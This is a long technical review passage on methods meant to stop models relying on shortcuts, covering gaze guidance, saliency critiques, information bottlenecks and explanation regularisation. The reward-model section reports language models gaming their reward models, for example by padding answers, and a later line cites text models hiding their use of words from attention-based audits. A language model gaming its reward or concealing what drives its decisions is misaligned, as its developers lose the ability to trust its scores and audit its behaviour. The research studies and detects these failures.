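Most robot datasets contain no gaze data, so researchers have looked for replacements. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes several of GABRIL's developers, uses a vision-language model to choose the objects that matter for the expert's action, such as a pedestrian on the road but not one on the pavement. Training then penalises network activity away from those objects.

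On GABRIL's driving data, this method scored 62.4% on familiar routes and 30.2% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 47.8% and 12.2% for plain imitation. It beat the best gaze-based method by about 2 points on each, which is less than the standard errors of 3.9 and 2.8, so the two sources of guidance may be equally good. Including objects' positions from the last few frames made a much bigger difference, raising the average score over four kinds of test from 28.3% to 41.0%. On a real robot arm with irrelevant objects in the background, the method lifted a carrot in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 1 for plain imitation.

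The vision-language model judges importance only once for each stretch of video in which the same objects are visible. If a pedestrian steps off the pavement during that stretch, the mask may still leave them out.

Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, apply a similar penalty to attention weights, as others have done with text models. A separate network predicts where a person would look, and the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the predicted gaze and the weights that the instruction gives to each image patch. The amount of pressure was critical:

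- With no penalty, the robot succeeded in 82.0% of simulated tasks.
- With a penalty weight of 0.001, it succeeded in 90.8%.
- With a weight of 0.01, it succeeded in 82.2%.
- With a weight of 10, it succeeded in 41.6%.

Pani and Yang conclude that gaze works better as a gentle hint than as a rule. The last result is weak evidence for this, because such a heavy penalty could have overwhelmed the loss for choosing the right movements. The lightest penalty still helped when the scene's appearance changed. Under altered lighting, the success rate on one set of tasks was 89.1% with the penalty and 77.2% without it.

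*GazeAct* (2026) provides real gaze recordings matched to a robot's camera views. Gaze helped most when the task depended on small objects, points of contact or target regions.

### Stories that interventions do not confirm

Many of these papers also present maps as evidence of what an agent has learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 reinforcement learning papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation for the behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as a claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

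Atrey and colleagues then tested three such stories by altering the state of a game:

- **The tunnel in Breakout.** Players of this game bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and a gap in the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. The gap was highly salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. But when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, or mirrored the whole scene, the saliency did not follow the gap consistently.
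- **The score in Amidar.** In this maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. The researchers froze it, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. The agent's performance suffered to different degrees, but the saliency of the score hardly changed.
- **Enemies in Amidar.** Nearby enemies looked more salient to people watching the maps. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial relationship between saliency and distance, and moving the enemies made no difference.

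The tunnel experiment measured where the saliency went, not where the agent sent the ball. It therefore removes the evidence that the agent aimed at gaps, but it doesn't show that the agent wasn't aiming at them. In Amidar, the map correctly suggested that the score mattered to the agent, but its brightness didn't show how. This fits the paper's conclusion that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but unreliable for confirming them.

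This criticism weakens the claim that SGQN agents are interpretable because they predict their own saliency maps, since even an accurate prediction of a map explains the agent no better than the map itself. The criticism doesn't undermine SGQN's scores, because replacing the background is itself an intervention, and the agents kept earning reward after it. A saliency map can be a useful training signal even if it explains the trained agent poorly.

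Bertoin and colleagues sensibly trained with guided backpropagation and kept two other methods for evaluation, because a measure that becomes a training target may stop being a good measure. The maps from those two methods also mostly highlighted the simulated body, but the comparison consists of a few example images, so it doesn't answer the objection.

### The same task in a different scene

The tests of SGQN and GABRIL measured how much reward agents earned when the scene looked different or contained a misleading cue, but never made two goals conflict. In the video hard test, the walker still earns reward for the same movements as in training, so an agent pursuing a proxy goal that those movements also satisfy would score the same as one pursuing the intended goal. Displaying the previous action in an Atari game tests whether the agent depends on that cue, but the game still awards points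 for the same things.

Human gaze could not have determined which goal an agent learned in CoinRun. In training, the coin was beside the end wall, so the blurred gaze mask of a player looking at the coin would probably cover the wall too. A network could match that mask perfectly whether its agent was heading for the coin, heading for the wall or just moving right.

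## Limiting how much information reaches the decision

Masks, explanation penalties and gaze all depend on a person or a program picking out the features that matter. An information bottleneck doesn't require that choice. It penalizes the model for each bit that its representation keeps, which is meant to make the model keep only the information it needs and discard the rest. But in training, the model needs whatever predicts the right answers, and a good shortcut predicts them well.

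### The objective and how to train on it

Let X be the input, Y the correct answer and Z the model's internal representation of X. The objective is to make

I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X)

as large as possible. The first term is how many bits Z provides about the answer, the second is how many bits it keeps about the input, and β is the price of each bit. At a price of zero, Z may as well be a copy of the input. At a high price, Z keeps only the bits that help most with the answer. Because of the data-processing inequality, a decision based on Z cannot contain more information about the input than Z does.

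For a network that reads images, calculating these quantities exactly is impractical, because it requires knowing how Z is distributed across all possible inputs. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both terms with bounds that a network can calculate one example at a time. Each training step works as follows:

1. An encoder reads the input x and produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of the K numbers that make up Z.
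2. The computer draws K random numbers ε from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and calculates z = μ + σε. The representation is therefore a blurred message, and σ sets how blurred it is.
3. A decoder reads only z and assigns a probability q(y|z) to the correct answer. The label loss is −log q(y|z).
4. The information charge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution for this input and a fixed reference distribution, usually the standard normal. For each number in Z it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).
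5. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to reduce the label loss plus β times the charge.

If the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, the penalty is zero and z carries no information about the input. If it outputs μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 for some input, the penalty is about 0.82 nats, or 1.2 bits. The encoder can reduce this penalty by moving μ towards 0 or raising σ towards 1, but either change makes z less informative. The average penalty is an upper bound on I(Z;X), the amount of information z carries about the input.

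Alemi and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with 256 numbers in Z. With β at 0.001, the network misclassified 1.13% of test images, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. The error rose sharply once β passed about 0.01. By then Z held less than 3.3 bits of information about the image, too little to tell ten digits apart.

They contrast their method with an earlier one in which the user has to specify which parts of the input to ignore, whereas a bottleneck can learn which parts are irrelevant. Under the objective, information is irrelevant if it doesn't help predict the training label. A smudge in the corner of a digit is therefore irrelevant, but the grey square that Ross and colleagues added to their digits is highly relevant, because its shade depended on the label throughout training.

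### Two cues and a price per bit

A bottleneck limits the amount of information but not its kind, as a small example shows. The label is one of two equally likely answers. The intended cue is right 90% of the time and the shortcut is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent given the label.

Each cue takes 1 bit to keep. The intended cue provides 0.531 bits of information about the label, and the shortcut provides 0.714. Because the two cues usually agree, together they provide 0.829 bits, less than the sum, and keeping both takes 1.584 bits rather than 2. The table gives the value of the objective for three encoders.

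| What Z keeps | Score | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended cue | 0.531 − β | 0.431 | 0.231 |
| Shortcut | 0.714 − β | 0.614 | 0.414 |
| Both | 0.829 − 1.584β | 0.670 | 0.354 |

Of the three options, keeping both cues scores best when the penalty β is below about 0.2, and keeping only the shortcut scores best above that. Keeping only the intended cue is never best, because it incurs the same penalty as the shortcut and is less informative about the label.

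Keeping both cues doesn't help much either. When the cues disagree, the shortcut is right 68% of the time, so a model that picks the more likely answer always follows the shortcut. Its accuracy is 95% in training, the same as with the shortcut alone, and falls to 50% if the shortcut becomes random.

These are only three of the possible encoders. Another could pass on the cues' shared answer when they agree and otherwise indicate only that they disagree. At β = 0.1 this scores 0.671, very slightly more than keeping both. Encoders that add noise can also keep part of a bit. But the objective has no term that distinguishes an intended cue from a shortcut, so using a better encoder would not make it favor the intended one.

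*Drop-Bottleneck* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses a variant that drops whole features instead of blurring them. Training adjusts each feature's probability of being dropped and penalizes the sum of the kept features' information. This sum ignores any overlap between features, so keeping both cues in the example would count as 2 bits. The method would then drop the intended cue once β passed about 0.115, a lower threshold than the standard bottleneck's.

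A bottleneck works well against distractions that carry no information about the target the researchers have chosen. Agents that explore out of curiosity can get stuck watching a screen of random images, because the images are always new to them. Kim and colleagues trained a representation of each state to keep only what helps relate it to the previous state. Random images don't help with this, so the representation can drop them. The resulting agents explored noisy 3D mazes better than agents trained with earlier methods. A useful shortcut differs from these images because it does carry information about the target.

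### Bottlenecks in reinforcement learning

Researchers began adding bottlenecks to agents in the late 2010s, mainly to stop them from memorising their training levels. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (Igl, Ciosek and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways agents differ from classifiers. Early in training, an agent has seen little beyond its starting positions, so accidental correlations are common. An agent also collects its own data, so a noisy representation can cause mistakes that end an episode before the agent reaches any reward.

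They therefore switched the noise off while the agent collected experience and whenever the network estimated future reward. Policy updates combined a version with noise and one without.

The first test was a grid of one to three connected rooms, with a new random layout in every episode. Agents with the bottleneck and selective noise reached the goal in 43% of two-room layouts and 21% of three-room layouts. All the other agents reached it in less than 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room layouts.

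The second test was CoinRun. Agents trained on 500 levels and played new levels of the highest difficulty. The bottleneck with selective noise beat a strong baseline that used altered images and a penalty on large weights. Two other common ways of adding noise made the baseline worse.

The coin was still at the right-hand end of these levels, though, so the improvement shows that the agents coped better with unfamiliar terrain, but not which goal they had learned. A bottleneck might even favour "move right", because when the coin is always in the same place, an agent can earn the full reward without encoding any information about it.

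Igl and colleagues also ran a more encouraging supervised experiment. Every input contained two signals that each identified its class, but only one carried over to the test data. All the networks fitted the training data perfectly, and the one with a bottleneck relied most on the signal that carried over. The objective doesn't explain this reliance, since either signal could be compressed into the same few bits. It may come from how networks learn when their representations are noisy. Igl and colleagues say that compression does not guarantee robustness when the data change, though they consider robustness a reasonable assumption for most environments.

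Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the physics of the task instead of the layout. They found that a high penalty on information from the start prevents an agent from learning a good policy, so they trained without noise at first and gradually raised β, the weight of the penalty. They write that the encoder then only has to learn to "forget" information.

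In one task, agents learned to balance a pole on a cart, training with pole lengths between 0.45 and 0.55 and push forces between 7 and 13. An ordinary agent failed at most other pole lengths. The agent with a bottleneck handled almost all lengths from 0.1 to 1.7 and forces from 1 to 40. It also scored above 195 out of 200 with a length of 6.8 and a force of 160. In another task, with a running robot whose body density varied, the benefit was smaller and appeared mostly at low densities.

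As β rose from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, the agent succeeded in more of the 20 unfamiliar settings, but above 10⁻⁵ the number dropped sharply. A developer who can't test in the new conditions may therefore have trouble finding the right value. The task stayed the same throughout, so the tests measured how robust the agent's skill was, not which goal it had learned.

### Charging an agent for following its instructions

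A bottleneck can also apply to a single input. *InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) limits how much an agent's actions depend on the goal it is given at the start of an episode, such as the location of a target room. "Goal" here means this instruction, not the agent's learned goal.

Let S be the current state, A the action and G the given goal. The agent maximises

expected reward − β I(A; G | S).

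The second term measures how much the agent's choices reveal about its goal to someone who already knows the state. It equals the average divergence between the agent's policy and a default policy, which is the agent's average behavior across all possible goals. The term therefore penalizes departures from the default policy, so the agent departs from it only where the reward justifies the penalty.

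Goyal and colleagues give the example of a T-shaped maze with a possible goal at either end of the top bar. The agent should walk forward along the stem whatever its goal is. It has to consult the goal only at the junction, which makes the junction a "decision state".

Suppose the goals are equally likely, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for choosing the correct branch and nothing for the wrong one. If the penalty measures information in bits, the best policy chooses the correct branch with odds of 2^(1/β) to 1. It chooses correctly 94% of the time at β = 0.25, but only 67% of the time at β = 1. As β increases, the agent gradually makes less use of its instruction.

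Agents trained in mazes of only two connected rooms had to find their way through mazes of ten small rooms. The agent with the penalty solved almost all of them, while an ordinary agent solved fewer than half. The penalised agent had presumably learned general habits, such as going through doors, that work for any goal. Goyal and colleagues then guided a new agent's exploration by giving it a bonus for reaching decision states, the places where the penalised agent would have consulted its goal.

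This penalty would be the wrong choice for the robots that ignore their instructions. They already lose little by doing so, and penalizing them for using an instruction would increase their incentive to ignore it.

### Limiting one camera and not the other

The clearest success of a bottleneck in a robot came from Hsu, Kim and colleagues (2022), who knew which input to limit. *Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands* compared a camera mounted on a robot's hand with a fixed camera pointed at the scene.

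They first trained robot arms to pick up an object using either a hand camera or a fixed camera, then tested them with a different table height, new table textures or extra objects. When a real arm had to pick up a sponge, both versions succeeded 85% of the time in the training conditions. In the altered conditions, the version with the hand camera succeeded 52% of the time and the one with the fixed camera 20%.

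The difference makes sense because, if the table is higher and the hand has moved up with it, the hand camera's view of the object barely changes, while the fixed camera shows a scene that never occurred in training. But the hand camera misses anything outside its narrow view. In two of the study's later tasks, the target started outside that view, on the left or right with equal probability, so the robot needed the fixed camera to choose the right direction.

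Hsu and colleagues therefore gave the robot both cameras, each with its own encoder, and put a bottleneck only on the fixed camera's encoder. They trained simulated arms on six tasks, such as pressing a button or inserting a peg, and then tested them with objects placed outside the area used in training. The table gives the average success rates.

| Cameras | Bottleneck | Success with objects in new places |
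|---|---|---|
| Hand | None | 69.6% |
| Fixed | None | 55.6% |
| Hand and fixed | None | 67.4% |
| Hand and fixed | On the fixed camera | 84.4% |
| Hand and fixed | On both cameras | 51.8% |

Adding the fixed camera without a limit did slightly worse on average than using the hand camera alone, although it helped in the two tasks that required it. This resembles the result of Jiang and colleagues, whose robot relied too much on its overhead camera. Limiting only the fixed camera gave the best result, and limiting both cameras gave the worst. Both used the same type of penalty, so the improvement must have depended on which cameras the researchers applied it to.

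The earlier example with two cues shows why. Suppose the penalty β applies only to the shortcut. At β = 0.3, keeping the intended cue alone now scores 0.531, keeping both scores 0.529, and keeping the shortcut alone scores 0.414. The intended cue wins narrowly, and its lead grows as β increases. The shortcut had won when every bit carried the same penalty. This approach requires knowing which input to penalize, and in this study the researchers learned that from their first set of experiments.

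Unlike a mask, the bottleneck still lets the robot use the fixed camera when it needs to. In the task where the target starts to the left or right, one bit from that camera is enough to choose a direction, and the benefit of that bit outweighs the penalty for using it. Penalizing the size of the fixed camera's representation without adding noise was much less effective, at 70.3%.

Two choices in the study probably make the figures optimistic. Hsu and colleagues tuned the strength of the bottleneck for each task on a sample of the new object positions, which a developer may not have, and they averaged the three best success rates from each training run. Neither choice seems likely to explain the gap of more than 30 points between the two robots with bottlenecks, because they averaged the results this way for every robot in the table and also tuned the penalties for the robot with two bottlenecks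 on the new positions.

### Bottlenecks on reward models

All these bottlenecks limit the information an agent can use to make decisions. A bottleneck can also limit what affects the agent's reward, which more directly influences the outcome the agent learns to pursue.

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If two responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the reward model predicts that people will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), which is about 73% when A scores one point higher than B.

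Reward models can learn shortcuts too. For example, people tend to prefer detailed answers, so a reward model may learn to favour long ones. The language model can then raise its score by padding its answers. This is a form of reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what people wanted.

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts a bottleneck inside the reward model. An encoder turns each response into a noisy representation, and a small network calculates the score from that representation alone. For each pair of responses, training raises the predicted probability of the human choice and penalizes the information kept about both responses. The language model itself has no bottleneck and still reads its whole prompt.

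The first test used a large reward model in place of human judges to label the training pairs. In one version of the data, the researchers deliberately reversed a quarter of the labels. With an ordinary reward model, the score it gave the language model's responses kept rising, but the large reward model's ratings of them eventually fell. With the bottleneck, both kept rising, even with the reversed labels.

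A second test used real human preferences and a language model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared the results. On prompts that asked for help, the version trained with the bottleneck won 54.5% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model, and lost 12.0%. Its advantage over stronger methods was smaller. On a separate set of prompts, it won 30.3% and lost 29.2% against a method that averages several reward models.

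Miao and colleagues describe the bottleneck as filtering out information that is irrelevant to human preferences. The two-cue example is a reason for some caution about that description. If longer answers win most comparisons in the training data, length counts as relevant under the objective, and a bottleneck may well keep it. A bottleneck should make reversed labels harder to fit, because they follow no pattern and memorising them takes many bits.

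### Detecting reward hacking from outliers

The bottleneck also helped detect reward hacking. When the researchers plotted the reward model's representations of responses, those that showed reward hacking tended to lie far from the responses the language model had written before reinforcement learning. The 2024 study measured this by grouping the new responses into clusters and adding up each cluster's distance from the nearest old response, weighted by the cluster's size. When an ordinary reward model provided the reward, this measure jumped between training steps 600 and 700.

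Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced this with a statistical test:

1. Pass a sample of the old responses through the bottleneck, and calculate the mean μ and covariance Σ of their representations. The covariance describes how widely the representations spread in each direction.
2. For each new response with representation s, calculate the Mahalanobis distance, √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)). This measures how far s is from the average relative to the usual spread. If a direction has a standard deviation of 0.1, a shift of 1 along it counts as a distance of 10.
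3. Calculate how likely a distance at least this large would be if the old representations followed a normal distribution. Flag the response if the probability is below 1%. With a two-number representation, this would flag any distance above about 3.03.
4. Report the share of new responses that are flagged, called the Mahalanobis outlier probability.

In ordinary conditions, about 1% of responses should be flagged by chance. A sharp rise in this rate during training suggests that the language model has started to exploit the reward model, and developers can use it as a signal to stop.

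The 2025 study also used the distance in training, subtracting a multiple of it from each response's reward. The more common safeguard penalizes changes in the probability of each word compared with the old model. Miao and colleagues argue that this restricts the model too much, since a good answer may use very different words from the old model's, while their penalty allows any wording that keeps the representation in a familiar region.

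The table compares their methods with an ordinary reward model combined with the common safeguard. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons won and lost, as judged by GPT-4. The rest were ties. "Harmless" prompts test how a model handles potentially harmful requests.

| Language model | Helpful: bottleneck | Helpful: bottleneck and distance penalty | Harmless: bottleneck | Harmless: bottleneck and distance penalty |
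|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 / 9.9 | 66.3 / 9.6 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 / 12.1 | 71.2 / 6.9 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 42.1 / 18.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 / 9.1 | 76.1 / 8.8 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 / 14.7 | 64.8 / 11.3 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 33.9 / 27.1 |

Without the distance penalty, the bottleneck easily beat the common safeguard on helpful prompts. On harmless prompts, it did slightly worse than the safeguard with Llama3 and clearly worse with Qwen, and some reward hacking remained late in training. With the penalty added, it beat the safeguard with all four models.

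The reward models also generalised somewhat better. On four benchmarks unlike their training data, the bottleneck raised every model's accuracy by 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. It usually made little difference on data like the training data. Language models trained with the bottleneck also wrote considerably shorter responses, which suggests that it reduced the preference for length, even though the objective doesn't guarantee this.

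The evidence for the outlier measure depends on GPT-4, which decided which responses counted as reward hacking, using a list of known symptoms such as excessive caution and repetition, and also judged the comparisons. A kind of hacking that is not on the list could be missed in both the labels and the comparisons. The measure works only with a reward model that has a bottleneck, because outliers in an ordinary one did not reliably correspond to hacking. It also detects unfamiliar responses rather than bad ones, so it could flag an unusually good answer or miss a hack that resembles the old responses. When training penalises the distance, the penalty itself helps lower the share of outliers, so a low share afterwards is weaker evidence that the hacking has stopped.

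*IR³* (2026) again focuses on the kind of information rather than the amount. It estimates the reward that a trained language model appears to pursue and splits it into a clean part and a part that comes from reward hacking. Developers can then retrain the model on the clean part alone, subtract the hacking part as a penalty, or keep the hacking part below a fixed ceiling. They can also generate several responses to each prompt and train on those that score well without hacking. All four options depend on putting each feature in the right part, which requires knowledge that a bottleneck was supposed to make unnecessary.

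## Checking whether a better explanation means a changed decision

Training that penalises a model's explanations usually improves them, because the penalty measures the explanations themselves. If an explanation map now highlights the right object, the model may have started to use that object, or only the map may have changed. In 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues published a detailed attempt to tell these two outcomes apart in image classifiers.

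### Four measurements

They measured each trained model in four ways:

- Accuracy with a randomised shortcut. The test images contain the same kind of shortcut as the training images, but it no longer predicts the answer, so a model that relies on it makes more mistakes.
- Accuracy on partial images. One set contains only the object and another only the shortcut. Subtracting the second accuracy from the first gives a rough measure of which evidence the model uses.
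- Plausibility, the agreement between the explanation and the human rationale. The main measure is the share of the explanation's total importance that falls on the object.
- Fidelity, the agreement between the explanation and what the decision depends on.

The first two measurements concern the model's decisions and don't involve explanations at all.

To measure fidelity, the researchers blanked out each image in n steps and checked after each step whether the model still gave its original answer. They did this twice, once starting with the parts that the explanation ranked as most important and once starting with the least important. Let Mᵢ be 1 if the answer survives i steps of the first kind and 0 if it doesn't, and let Lᵢ be the same for the second kind. The score is the sum over all steps of

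(Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³.

The cubed term gives the early steps most of the weight. A good explanation scores highly because blanking its top-ranked parts changes the answer quickly, while blanking its bottom-ranked parts leaves it unchanged for many steps.

Suppose a classifier relies on a coloured patch in one quarter of the image, and its answer changes as soon as that quarter goes blank. An explanation that assigns all importance to the patch has a plausibility of zero, but with four steps its fidelity score is 1 + 0.42 + 0.13, or about 1.55, the maximum. An explanation that assigns 90% of importance to the object and ranks the patch last has a plausibility of 90% and a fidelity of −1.55. High fidelity therefore doesn't show that a model uses the right features, because the most faithful explanation of this classifier shows that it relies on a shortcut.

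### Three shortcuts and four objectives

The classifiers in the 2026 study had to recognise ten kinds of clothing and accessories, pasted onto photographs at random sizes, angles and positions. Each training set had 20,000 images and one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a type of background photograph that went with each class, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, compared with 10% by chance. The researchers trained a convolutional network that started from random weights and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

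*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combined four training objectives, and a later study tested each one separately by adding it to the usual label loss. Two of the objectives use the object's outline to edit the training images, and the other two use it to correct the explanation.

| Objective | What it trains the model to do | Effect on accuracy with a random shortcut | Effect on plausibility |
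|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Classify the object with everything else removed | Clearest gains, for patches and strongly correlated backgrounds | Modest gains |
| Uncertainty | Give every class the same probability when the object is covered | Rarely helps | No consistent gain |
| Invariance | Put no importance outside the object | Small, inconsistent gains | Clear gains |
| Alignment | Match the importance map to the object's outline | Small, inconsistent gains | Clear gains |

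The shortcuts worked as intended. As the correlation grew stronger, ordinary classifiers did better on test images that kept it and worse on images where the shortcut was random, especially when the shortcut was a patch or a tint.

Training on foreground-only images (the sufficiency objective) raised average accuracy on images with a random shortcut by up to 4.8 percentage points. The two objectives that act on explanations raised it by at most 1.6 points, even though they raised average plausibility by up to 14 points. On images without a shortcut, none of the objectives improved accuracy notably, so the gains seem to come from correcting reliance on the shortcut rather than from better training in general.

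Even these accuracy gains are probably optimistic. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the weight of each objective by its accuracy on the images with a random shortcut, then reported accuracy on the same images. A developer who doesn't know what the shortcut is couldn't choose the weights this way. Accuracy also often fell on test images that kept the training correlation, as expected when a model stops using a cue that still works there. A developer who looked only at ordinary test accuracy might therefore discard the better model.

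Results on the partial images mostly agreed with these. Training on foreground-only images moved the convolutional network away from the shortcut and towards the object, most clearly with patches and strongly correlated backgrounds. Accuracy on the foreground-only test images is weaker evidence than it looks, because they show an object on a plain background of the dataset's average colour, exactly like the images that the sufficiency objective adds to training. The network could therefore get better at them without changing how it handles ordinary images. Accuracy on shortcut-only images doesn't have this problem for the sufficiency objective, but it has a similar one for the uncertainty objective, which trains the model to make uncertain predictions when the object is missing.

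Using all four objectives together didn't give the sum of their separate benefits. It helped with some patches but often caused comparatively large losses on images that kept the training correlation. The researchers reused the weights they had chosen for each objective separately, so tuning the weights together might give better results. The transformer started out more accurate, with less room to improve, but its results led to the same conclusions.

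### Why the tint was harder to remove

None of the objectives worked reliably against the tint. Isolating the object removes a patch in the corner and most of a background photograph, but a tint covers the object too. The foreground-only images therefore still contain the shortcut, and training on them still rewards the model for using it.

Correcting the explanation has the same weakness. A network can read the tint from the object's own pixels, and the explanation then looks plausible because it assigns all the importance to the object. An outline can specify which pixels the network should use, but not which property of those pixels. Giving each training image a random tint would be a more direct remedy, although a developer would first have to suspect that colour was the problem.

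### Explanations that training did not target

Dembinsky and colleagues trained models using the input gradient as the explanation, then checked them with six explanation methods. Plausibility improved most consistently for the input gradient and for two methods that average many gradients. One averages them over 64 noisy copies of the image, and the other, integrated gradients, averages them along a path from a blank image to the real one. The improvements were weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which remove regions of the image and measure how the output changes.

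This difference follows from what the methods measure. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and removing a region is a large one. As the step function example showed, a network's output can be flat around every training image and still change when a feature disappears. Training on gradients flattens the slope outside the object. That flattening also shows up in other measures that average slopes, but it has a less certain effect on how the output changes when a whole region is blanked out.

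Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, found a similar pattern on handwritten digits with a grey square in the corner. Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) means correcting a model's explanations during training. The table shows how much of the square each explanation method highlighted, so lower numbers are better.

| Method used to check | No penalty | Penalty on input gradients | Penalty on Grad-CAM | Both penalties |
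|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 23.1% | 0.0% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7% | 13.3% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% | 33.3% | 29.6% |

Each penalty worked best on the kind of explanation it targeted. LIME still gave the square considerable importance after every penalty, but it was probably overestimating. The earlier comparison of methods showed that the penalty on input gradients recovered all the accuracy lost because of the squares, so the decisions can't have depended on the square very much by then. Friedrich and colleagues instead take the LIME results as a sign that the model still relies on wrong reasons.

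In another experiment, they rewarded the network for placing Grad-CAM importance on the digit. Accuracy recovered almost as much, yet Grad-CAM highlighted more of the square than before (46.8% compared with 38.7%). The decisions improved while the explanation got worse, so someone who looked only at the maps would have concluded that training had failed.

### Attention in text models

Training a text model can correct the explanation in one layer and leave the explanations in other layers largely unchanged. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, adding a penalty when the last layer's attention weights did not match the words that justified the label. They then scored how well various explanations ranked those words above the others, where 100 is a perfect ranking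 and 50 is chance.

The score for last-layer attention rose from 35.6 to 78.6. The scores for two methods that trace each word's influence through the whole network changed much less, from 59.0 to 64.5 and from 58.5 to 58.4. The classifiers also did slightly better on reviews from other sources. On one set of film reviews, their F1 score, a measure of classification performance, rose from 91.0 to 93.1. Most of the evidence from the other explanations is against the idea that they did better because they relied more on the right words. Part of the gain came from fewer training runs that generalised badly.

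Ferreira and colleagues then required a much closer match, using an explanation that combines the attention weights of every layer. This time the other explanations changed too, and one of the whole-network scores rose from 57.5 to 81.3. The classifiers probably relied more on the chosen words, but they did worse on every set of reviews, and their score on the same film reviews fell to 89.6. So a real change in the features a model uses can still lower its performance, perhaps because the chosen words leave out context the model needs.

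*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) showed that text models can give little attention to specified words while still using them, so auditing a model by its attention can miss words that it uses.

### Two earlier warnings

Well before 2026, researchers had reason to doubt the link between explanations and decisions. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues expected models that generalise well to have saliency maps that match expert knowledge.

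The first test supported this. A network had to count crosses in an image, and during training a small box indicated the answer by which bottom corner it was in. In the test, the box was in the wrong corner. An ordinary network got almost everything wrong. Across the methods tested, better saliency correlated with better performance.

The next two tasks used real chest X-rays. In one, the networks had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the training images with this condition came from one of two hospital datasets. In the other, they had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the training images with pneumonia had been taken from the same side of the body, front or back. In each task, the test images reversed the relationship. The table gives each network's test score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also gives the overlap between the network's saliency map and the region that should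 matter, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover.

| Training | Enlarged heart: score | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: score | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pixels outside the region shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Same internal activity with and without shuffling | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial version of the same idea | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
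| GradMask, a penalty on the gradient of the difference between the two classes | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| The 2017 gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The network that detected pneumonia best had a slightly worse saliency map than the ordinary network. The network trained with GradMask had the best map but did no better than guessing. In detecting an enlarged heart, shuffling the pixels gave the highest score and left the overlap roughly unchanged, while two other methods improved both the score and the overlap.

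Viviano and colleagues concluded that poor generalisation may not always have a cause that someone can outline on the image. X-rays taken from the front and back differ across the whole picture, including inside the lungs, so restricting a network to the lungs doesn't hide which side the X-ray was taken from. The later experiments with tints show the same problem more clearly. Viviano and colleagues also note that they used small medical datasets with large differences between training and test, so the lack of a strong link may not hold everywhere.

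The second warning came from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. These models often guess from the question alone. If most training questions about sports have the answer "tennis", a model can score well by answering "tennis" without using the picture. A common test therefore changes how often each answer occurs relative to the training data. Two methods, HINT and SCR, had improved results on this test by training models to be sensitive to the image regions that people considered relevant.

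In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with useless cues. In one version they marked the regions people had considered irrelevant, and in others they assigned importance at random.

| Visual cues in training | Test accuracy with HINT | Test accuracy with SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
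| From people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, the same throughout training | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed in every round of training | 48.1% | 49.2% |

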